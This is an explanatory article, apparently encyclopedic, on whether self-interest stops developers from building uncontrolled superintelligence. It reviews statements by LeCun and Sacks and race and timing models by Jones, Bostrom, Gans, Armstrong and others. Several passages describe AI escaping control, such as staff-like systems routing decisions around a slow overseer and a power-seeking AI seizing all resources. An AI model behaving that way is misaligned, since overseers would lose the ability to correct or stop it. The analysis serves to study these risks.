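# Whether rational self-interest deters developers from building uncontrolled superintelligence

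## The argument that no one would build what they cannot control

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains that matter. Nobody has built one yet, though several of the largest technology companies aim to. Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns loss of control, and a system is "uncontrolled" when its builder can no longer correct, stop or direct it. At worst, losing control would be a catastrophe that destroys the builder's own stake along with everyone else's.

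Developers are the organizations that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems in existence at a given time. Most are companies, called labs in the field, though they may in time include states. More than 1,200 lab employees signed a petition in July 2026 calling for governments to be able to slow the labs down, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Other people think self-interest already restrains developers, because one that stood to lose everything along with everyone else would stop by itself.

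### The argument in steps

An uncontrolled superintelligence harms its maker too, since the maker lives in the same world as everyone else. It is also worthless as property, because a company cannot sell the services of a system that ignores instructions and a general cannot command one. A maker who wants to live and prosper therefore has much to lose and nothing to gain by finishing such a system, and will not finish it.

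This reasoning is appealing because it doesn't depend on altruism, laws or treaties. A factory owner can profit from dumping waste in a river because the people who drink the water live somewhere else, but anyone who releases an uncontrolled superintelligence would be exposed to the harm too.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents a formal version of this argument in which the decision-maker is itself a machine. It starts from the paperclip AI, a stock thought experiment about a system that pursues one harmless-sounding goal at everyone's expense. To make more paperclips, this AI might want to switch on a second AI that specialises in gathering power. But the second AI would put every resource into gathering more power and return none to the first. The first AI would then face the same control problem that humans face with it, and under the model's assumptions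 it leaves the second one off.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the first superintelligent AI understands how to improve itself and everything that would follow from doing so. Human developers lack this foresight, so the result does not apply to them without a further argument about how well they understand what they are making.

Hardly anyone sets out to build a system that will certainly escape control. Developers instead have to decide whether to build one that might. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), perfectly controlled AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and the imperfect ones may still look attractive to deploy when developers face pressure from competitors.

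### LeCun and Sacks

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, stated the claim plainly at a press event in Paris in June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He said that a future AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and added, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

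In a post that DailyAI dates to 29 October 2023, he told the physicist Max Tegmark that Tegmark and his allies were "giving ammunition" to lobbyists who wanted to ban open AI research. He added that people and organisations develop AI and that they are capable of doing the right things. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying that calls to regulate AI research and development imply that those people are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

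Three of LeCun's four words describe developers whom self-interest would not stop. An incompetent developer would miss the danger, a reckless one would see it and ignore it, and a self-destructive one would accept dying. "Evil" adds little, since an evil developer who wants to live has the same reason to stop as a kind one. LeCun finds all four implausible as descriptions of the people he works with. But none of them describes a competent, careful, sane and decent developer, which may still go ahead because it expects a rival to.

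His confidence also rests on his view of the engineering. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 conversation with the computer scientist Andrew Ng about a proposed pause in AI training, LeCun doubted that people could be clever enough to build superintelligence and yet too stupid to give it good objectives. He called that a "very, very strong assumption". He likes to compare AI with the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make one safe, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. He made the same comparison in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, where the editors added a note that the trial and error behind aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. The analogy is weak on this point because the aviation industry survived each crash and could learn from it, while a developer that loses control of a superintelligence may not get a second attempt.

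Three years later, David Sacks made a more commercial version of the claim. Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to be the White House's AI czar. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for "pacing" the frontier, which means developing no faster than safety work can keep up with, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. Sacks replied "go ahead" in a post on 13 September 2026, which Townhall (2026) reproduced.

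He thought the courts and customers were already pushing the labs that way. He argued that "you face massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack" and that "the market already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways." After an episode involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, he considered it "simply good business" for the two labs to give up some raw power in exchange for reliability. He wanted product liability to discipline the labs, without an additional approval regime. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe has already chosen strict product-liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026.

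Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, agreed about the customers, writing that people need agents they can trust to do what they ask. He also wrote that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) could become "the gating factor for scaling". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reported his remark alongside Sacks's.

Sacks's claim is narrower than LeCun's and easier to believe. It covers harms on the scale of a cyberattack, after which courts can still award damages, customers can leave and the company can pay, though its owners lose no more than they invested. The courts, customers and company might not survive a catastrophe, so liability can only restrain a developer in advance, and only up to the value of what the developer owns. Sacks does not seem to expect harms much larger than a cyberattack. In CBS News'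 *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He also admitted in his post that he could not see what the labs see in their unreleased models.

Nielsen (2025), who is himself worried about superintelligence, supports the part of the argument about motives. In *ASI existential risk*, he considers the common charge that people dismiss the danger out of greed, and finds it too glib. They may want money and power, he argues, but they have "far more interest in remaining alive". He concludes that the two sides sincerely differ in their assumptions. If he is right, a developer who presses on does not expect to die, so the wish to survive gives it no reason to stop.

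Nielsen also thinks the deeper danger is the power that even an obedient superintelligence would give people who want to do harm. The self-interest argument does not apply to this danger, because the builder wants a system that obeys.

### The same premise as advice

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, accepts LeCun's premise that an uncontrolled superintelligence is useless to its maker. LeCun predicts from this that developers will stop, but Aguirre sees them continuing and tells them that they should stop.

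In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) described why companies and states are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. Labour costs make up a substantial share of a world economy of about $100 trillion, and a company whose AI replaced workers outright could capture part of that. States fear that whoever builds AGI first will gain an insurmountable military advantage. Aguirre argued that both are wrong to assume the winner could keep its gains, because AGI would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He also wanted strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault, for developers of the most dangerous systems, so he evidently thought existing law too weak a deterrent.

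Aguirre developed the case later that year in *Control Inversion* (2025), arguing that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He illustrated the difficulty with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company, so that weeks of work go by whenever the executive sleeps. Even without malice, the staff could start routing decisions around someone who is almost never available. Aguirre concluded that the first developer of superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all". Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, called the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435* (2025).

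Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, gave states similar advice. The United States might race to build superintelligence if it assumes that the technology would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argued that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because racing raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the system, and damage to liberal democracy.

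If Aguirre is right about the technology, the race he describes counts against LeCun's prediction, at least so far. But the race doesn't show why the prediction fails, because the developers may think Aguirre is wrong about control, plan to stop later, or fear a rival more than the technology.

### Two games

We need two ideas from the theory of choice to sort out those explanations. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. If a project has nine chances in ten of gaining 10 and one chance in ten of losing 50, its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4, and a developer that cares only about expected value goes ahead. If the chance of ruin rises to two in ten, the expected value falls to 8 − 10 = −2, and the developer stops. The break-even point is one in six, so fear of ruin deters this developer only when the risk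 is higher than that.

Two more quantities matter when the danger lasts for years. The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The discount rate is how much less a player values a gain for each unit of time the player must wait.

The other idea is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. It matters because what a developer should do often depends on what it expects others to do. In the table below, developers A and B each either pause (or hold back in some other way) or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order affects the equilibria.

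In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does one point better by racing in both cases, so its best choice doesn't depend on what it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

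In a trust dilemma, each player prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they believe about each other. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pause. The expected payoff to A is 4*q* from pausing and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from racing, so pausing is better when *q* exceeds one half. A developer that thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to pause will race, even though it would much prefer that neither did.

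The two tables differ in whether racing alone beats pausing together. A developer that expects a solo race to end in loss of control will rank it below a shared pause, and may be in the trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman's survival-first states are. This partly supports LeCun's side, because a shared pause becomes stable once the players reach it. But it falls short of his claim, because self-interest alone would guarantee that nobody builds only if a developer preferred pausing even while its rival raced. In both games, pausing while the rival races is the worst outcome for a developer.

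### Four conditions

The discussion so far rests on assumptions about what developers want. Economists call a choice rational if it best serves the chooser's preferences, whatever they are, and those preferences can include ego. A founder who cares more about being first than about staying alive, and who builds on that basis, is rational in this sense. The claim that no rational developer would build an uncontrolled superintelligence therefore rules out nothing unless it specifies the developer's preferences. The version worth testing concerns rational self-interest in a narrower sense: choosing what best serves one's own survival and material gain, given what one expects others to do. In that sense, fear of loss deters a developer only if four conditions hold.

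For self-interest to deter a developer, the developer has to bear the loss. In a catastrophe it does, but it counts only its own share. The danger to others, which it therefore ignores, is a hazard externality. When billions of people stand to lose alongside one company, nearly all of the danger is of this kind.

To be deterred, a developer must expect the loss early enough to act on it. LeCun's claim is conditional, beginning with "if you realize", and the 2017 model gets its result by assuming a machine that realizes everything.

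Self-interest deters a lab only if the lab's restraint would make a difference despite its rivals. A lab that stops while another builds uncontrolled superintelligence suffers the same catastrophe and forgoes the profits in the meantime.

Finally, the argument assumes that developers value nothing above safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions in passing that many influential people desire power for its own sake. Someone willing to accept a one-in-ten chance of dying to be the first to build superintelligence would go ahead even after recognizing the danger and weighing the loss.

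## What a single developer with no rival would choose

Suppose one developer is so far ahead that it has no rivals to worry about. It can build a superintelligence now, build it later or never build it, and it cares only about itself. Let *p* be the probability that building ends in catastrophe, and give catastrophe a value of zero. Building is then better than not building if

(1 − *p*) × value of success > value of not building.

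The break-even point, or cut-off, for *p* is therefore 1 − (value of not building ÷ value of success).

Suppose a selfish founder has 40 years left to live, but would have 1,000 if all went well, because an obedient superintelligence might cure ageing. If every year counts equally, building is the better choice whenever the probability of dying as a result is below 1 − 40/1,000, or 0.96. This founder would build even when 95 per cent sure of dying.

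Few people would take that bet, perhaps because the nine-hundredth extra year seems worth less than the first. A common way to model this is to let value grow with the logarithm of the number of years. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.69 and that of 1,000 is about 6.91, so a life 25 times as long is less than twice as valuable. This lowers the cut-off to 1 − 3.69/6.91, or about 0.47.

That figure depends on the value given to death. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, giving death a value of zero treats dying today as equivalent to having one year left. The cut-off is 0.34 for a founder who sees dying today as equivalent to having one month left, and 0.25 for one who sees it as equivalent to having one day left. In each case, a founder who put *p* at 10 per cent would build.

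### What money and longer life are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk extra wealth could justify. The decision-maker in his model is a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. Because everyone gains or dies together, population size cancels out, so the same calculation applies to one selfish person who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year.

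The results depend mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, welfare grows with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2 or more, welfare can't rise above a fixed limit, however much consumption grows.

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, and each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. Jones estimates that Americans now value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, and the ratio rises as they get richer. With γ at 1, consumption must grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten. That takes 40 years, over which the risk of extinction adds up to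 about one in three. With γ at 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk.

He also calculated the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking when the AI is adopted. He assumed that without the AI, consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year and people would live for 100 years on average.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and 200-year lives |
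|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, ordinary growth already provides about 93 per cent of the greatest welfare that consumption can give. Infinite consumption would add only the remaining 7 per cent, so it justifies a risk of at most about 7 per cent. Longer life has no such ceiling, because each added year adds its full value.

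The people who run AI companies are already rich, and Jones notes that the rich should be less willing to gamble. With γ at 2, his formula implies that someone who consumes 100 times the American average would accept at most a 0.07 per cent risk of death in return for infinite consumption, down from 7.1 per cent for the average American. The same person would still accept a risk of about 25 per cent if success also doubled life expectancy. A rich and selfish founder with these preferences would therefore accept very little risk of death for more money, but might accept much more for a longer life.

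### Bostrom's surgery argument

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats longer life as the main benefit of building superintelligence. The paper surprised many of his readers because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the control problem to a wide audience. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive is on course to die too.

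Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would always face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then lengthen the average life if *p*, the probability that the launch kills everyone, is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

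Discounting at 3 per cent a year lowers the cut-off in his formula from 97 per cent to about 44. His allowance for diminishing value lowers it less. On a scale where 0 means that every year counts equally and 1 means that value grows with the logarithm of years, he mainly uses 0.26, a figure he takes from research in health economics. For the founder with 40 years left, that would give a cut-off of 91 per cent, compared with 96 per cent at 0 and 47 per cent at 1.

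Bostrom wrote that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. Even so, Clark (2026) headed his summary in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had objected to this risk of misreading in the forum discussion of the paper. He also argued that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children. Another commenter compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, complained in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

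These are good objections to using the paper as a guide for society. But they all depend on concerns beyond the builder's own survival and gain, so they give a purely selfish builder no reason to refuse. If anything, the commenter's comparison makes the paper more relevant to such a builder.

### The value of waiting

A better reply is that a selfish developer without rivals can also wait for safety research to lower *p* and build later, an option the inequality omits because it compares only building now with never building. Jones acknowledged this in his conclusion. Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing to Jones's model, and in August 2025 corrected a programming error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

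Bostrom assumes that the chance of dying is the same every year, which for the founder with 40 years left is 1 in 40. Waiting a year means one more year of ordinary life and a lower *p*, but also a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch. If *p* is 50 per cent, waiting is worthwhile when the year lowers it by more than about 1.2 percentage points; if *p* is 10 per cent, the threshold is about 2.2 points. If *p* is below 2.4 per cent, the founder should build now, even if another year's work would remove the danger entirely.

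The gains from waiting can be large. Building now at a *p* of 50 per cent gives the founder 500 expected years. If five years of safety work would cut *p* to 20 per cent, waiting raises the expected years to about 710.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The percentages in the left-hand column are relative, so a 10 per cent reduction takes *p* from 20 per cent to 18.

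| Yearly reduction in *p* | Starting *p* of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build now | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| 10% | Build now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Without any progress there is nothing to wait for. With very fast progress the wait is short because the work is soon done.

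The table does not show the risk that remains at launch. Under these assumptions, the level of risk at which a selfish builder stops waiting depends on the speed of safety progress and not on the starting risk. If *p* falls by 10 per cent of its value each year, the builder launches when it reaches about 19 per cent. Such a builder might wait nine years and then take almost a one in five chance of killing everyone.

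A builder who cared about humanity as a whole would wait longer than a selfish one, who hurries because they expect to die of something else. With the same 10 per cent progress, a builder who wanted only to prevent human extinction, and who thought other causes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing it about each year, would wait until *p* was below 1 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

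Bostrom's constant death rate probably overstates how much of a hurry real founders are in, though. The 1 in 40 chance of dying each year is an average over a remaining lifetime, and most of the danger comes in old age. If a healthy middle-aged founder has a 1 in 300 chance of dying in the next year, by the same calculation they should keep waiting until *p* is about 2 per cent. They might accept more risk as they grew older while waiting. Bostrom expects the old and the sick to prefer earlier launches than the young and healthy.

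He also thinks the timing of a pause matters. Once a system exists, researchers can test it and use it to speed up their work, so he advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before deploying it. In one of his scenarios AGI is five years away, and the best pause after it arrives is about 9 months if the initial risk is 20 per cent and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. This works only if the builder can keep control of the system while studying it. If control could fail in the laboratory, much of the danger would come before the pause began.

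In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Gan explains that slowing down gives safety researchers more time but also adds months of exposure to the model in use. If all the danger came from that exposure and safety knowledge grew only with time, going slower could increase the total risk.

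In the main scenario of Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer going at full speed would lower its total hazard over development by about 0.08 if it delayed by one month. In the model, a developer with no rival and no concern for customers loses only 0.25 per cent a month to discounting, so it should slow down. Gan describes a lab that works on safety first and then follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. Delay reduces the risk this much only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard it removes.

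### A builder who is certain to lose control

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans studies the extreme case, in which the paperclip AI leaves a power-seeking AI switched off. He imagines an economy in which stronger agents take what weaker ones hold. The paperclip AI starts with no strength. If it could use resources to gain strength, and each addition brought in more resources than it used, it would keep adding strength until it had taken everything.

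Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on another AI with a narrow goal, and that gaining power requires an AI built for that purpose. The new AI would have a different goal from the paperclip AI, want more than its maker has, and be strong enough to take it. In the inequality, *p* is then 1 and the left-hand side is zero, so the paperclip AI holds back if not building has any positive value.

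This part of the argument also applies to people. As LeCun says, a selfish human who was certain of losing both control and everything else would not build a superintelligence. Gans's assumption that the builder must hand power to a separate agent fits humans better than machines. He concedes that his result might not hold for an AI that could upgrade itself while keeping its original goals, but anything human developers build is a separate agent.

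The certainty does not carry over to developers who think they might keep control, since they put *p* below 1 and so still face a gamble. The paperclip AI also has a safe alternative, because it can switch on research AIs that have no power to take anything from it. Human developers may not be able to separate research ability from the ability to gain power so cleanly, because one general system could be good at both.

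Safe alternatives, where they exist, strengthen the case for holding back. Suppose AI that people can control would give the founder 80 more years instead of 40. The cut-off falls from 0.96 to 0.92 if the founder values all years equally, and from 0.47 to 0.37 if the founder values them logarithmically. Bostrom similarly finds that builders should wait longer if ordinary medicine sharply reduces death rates first.

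### Assumed inputs

Most of the numbers that matter in these models are assumptions. Jones describes his yearly extinction risks of 1 and 2 per cent as "completely made up". With γ at 1, the best choice is 40 years of use if the risk is 1 per cent and no use if it is 2 per cent. The 75 per cent in Gan's scenario is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also reports results for 25 per cent.

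The models can therefore show that a selfish builder may rationally accept a substantial chance of catastrophe, but not whether the real danger is below any builder's cut-off, or what builders believe about *p*. Even a careful builder might be unable to tell whether the danger is below its cut-off. In one version of his model, Bostrom adds repeated safety tests and assumes that they usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. With tests like these, a founder who planned to launch at 19 per cent would not know when the risk was low enough.

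## One-time race models in which safety costs speed

A developer with a rival loses ground by waiting for safety research, whereas the lone developer in the last section could wait because nobody else was going to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of this trade-off, which later papers have extended and disputed.

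"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has won, only its precautions affect the risk, because the losers don't deploy their AIs.

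A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most 1 point, which is twice the full range of capabilities if μ is 0.5 but only a tenth of the range if μ is 10.

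### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the laggard is behind by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by going below *s* − *D*. Undercutting is therefore worth almost *s* − *D* to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard has no reason to undercut as long as

*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

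The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

With *e* = 0.8 and *D* = 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. To win, the laggard would have to choose a level just below 0.05, which would be worth just under 0.05 to it. It does slightly better by letting the leader win, which is worth 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

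Both teams would do much better if the laggard let the leader take complete precautions. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.25, and the laggard 0.2 instead of 0.05. But the leader can't count on the laggard to hold back, because the laggard could then win with a safety level just under 0.8 and get almost 0.8.

A bigger lead or less enmity makes the race safer. In this example, the leader would take complete precautions if its lead were 0.8, or if enmity were 0.2. If the teams were exactly level, neither would take any precautions and disaster would be certain.

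### More teams, and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk for any number of teams, under three assumptions about what the teams know. These are the results of their formulas when enmity is 0.8:

| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
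| 5 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, but for different reasons. When every team knows everything, the danger comes from having a second team close behind the leader, which is more likely with more teams. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so it is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. When no team knows anything, each of five teams has only a one in five chance of winning, and only the winner's precautions matter. Cutting corners still adds just as much speed, so each team chooses less safety.

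As an exception, adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the risks and are less likely to win against a large field. With enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8, but the risk at that point is only about 5 per cent in both cases.

Ignorance of capability is the safest condition in the table, and Armstrong and colleagues didn't think it far-fetched. They wrote in 2013 that AI researchers knew their own resources fairly well but had little idea how hard AI would be to build, and so were effectively ignorant of their own capability.

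It is less clear whether the risk falls when teams know about each other. With two teams, knowing each other's capabilities lowers the risk slightly when μ is 1 and raises it when μ is 2.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

The team with the higher score always wins in this model, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome partly a matter of chance. Its players are two states, and a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5 and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches *D*/*e* and the laggard's approaches (1 − *e*) times the leader's, which is 0.05 in the example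 above.

Cutting corners is less tempting when it barely changes who wins. As *m* approaches zero, both states choose complete safety however much they dislike each other. If each state knows at most its own capability, the risk rises steadily with *m* wherever it is above zero.

Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know how far apart they are. States compete less when they learn the gap is large and cut corners when they learn it is small. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge was safer when *m* was below 6, and private knowledge was safer above 6. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about too much information therefore applies mainly to races that a small edge would decide.

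Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as a technology gets closer, and they cite the atomic bomb as evidence. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942 American scientists could forecast the remaining time quite accurately, and the project went ahead despite Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so it is unclear how much of the change came from decisiveness and how much from enmity.

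They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, and both become less careful. Suppose the two states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. Their formula then gives a safety level 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless the level was already at its maximum.

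### Dividing the industry among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of "doom" if AGI arrives. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

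They also find a critical number of firms above which the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm values winning at 50 and doom at −100, and AGI brings a 40 per cent chance of doom whoever builds it. The winner's expected value is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI faces the same danger without the prize, so its expected value is −40. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0, but if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm would rather be the winner. Dziuda gave the reason as "Because other firms are racing" in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work.

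This is the clearest case so far against the claim that rational self-interest prevents anyone from building a system that is a bad bet for its maker. The firms understand the danger and bear the loss, but a firm that stopped alone would not save itself.

In this model, if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may be why some firms support regulation, since a rule that binds every firm eases the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

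Limits on computing power are less reliable. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the chance of doom, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, giving them more resources may make AGI safer because they can work on safety as well as speed.

Gan also finds that adding labs makes each lab race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same. If each new lab adds its own hazard, the labs may do less capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

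### How much worse disaster is than defeat

The risk of disaster in the *Racing to the Precipice* model depends heavily on how bad a disaster is for a team compared with losing. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity. At *e* = 0.8, losing is four-fifths as bad for the team as a disaster for everyone, and at *e* = 1 it is just as bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

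Suppose instead that disaster is worth −*d* to each team. The same reasoning about the laggard now gives

*s* = *D*(1 + *d*)/*e*.

With *e* = 0.8 and *D* = 0.2 as before, the leader's safety level is 0.25 when *d* is 0, 0.5 when *d* is 1, and 1 when *d* is 3. The chance of disaster falls from 75 per cent to zero as *d* rises from 0 to 3, although the technology and the lead stay the same. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also allow the harm from disaster to exceed the value of victory, and find that two states may then both prefer to pause.

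This formula uses the laggard's values of *d* and *e*, so even a leader that greatly fears disaster has to cut its precautions until the laggard no longer wants to overtake it.

Developers who care only about their own survival and material gain seem to have little reason for high enmity. The founder in the last section hoped to live 1,000 years after building an obedient superintelligence, but a rival's obedient superintelligence might cure ageing too. If the founder expected to live 900 years after a rival's win and valued all years equally, *e* would be 0.1, and a gap of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. A founder would have an *e* of 0.8 only if they expected something much worse from the rival or cared a great deal about winning for its own sake.

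But even a strong fear of disaster doesn't always help. If the gap is zero, the formula gives no safety, however large *d* is. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where catastrophe is worth −1, losing is worth 0, and winning may be worth very little. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its version of a technology. Looser restrictions make that version more competitive, and the danger to everyone depends on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses.

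Suppose winning is worth only 0.1 and the slightest edge decides the contest. If two players choose the same restrictions, each has an even chance of winning. Either could loosen its restrictions slightly and be almost certain to win, while adding almost nothing to the danger. Both therefore keep loosening their restrictions until none are left.

If the chance of catastrophe is then 50 per cent, each player's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.475, compared with 0.05 if both had stayed within safe limits. A player that tightened its restrictions alone would expect −0.5, because its rival would still keep the risk at 50 per cent and would win the race.

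One side's preference for safety doesn't prevent this. Polborn finds that the player who values winning most determines how reckless an equilibrium can be, and that the others match its restrictions. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending human life. Compton later set a limit of about three in a million on that risk, and the work continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower.

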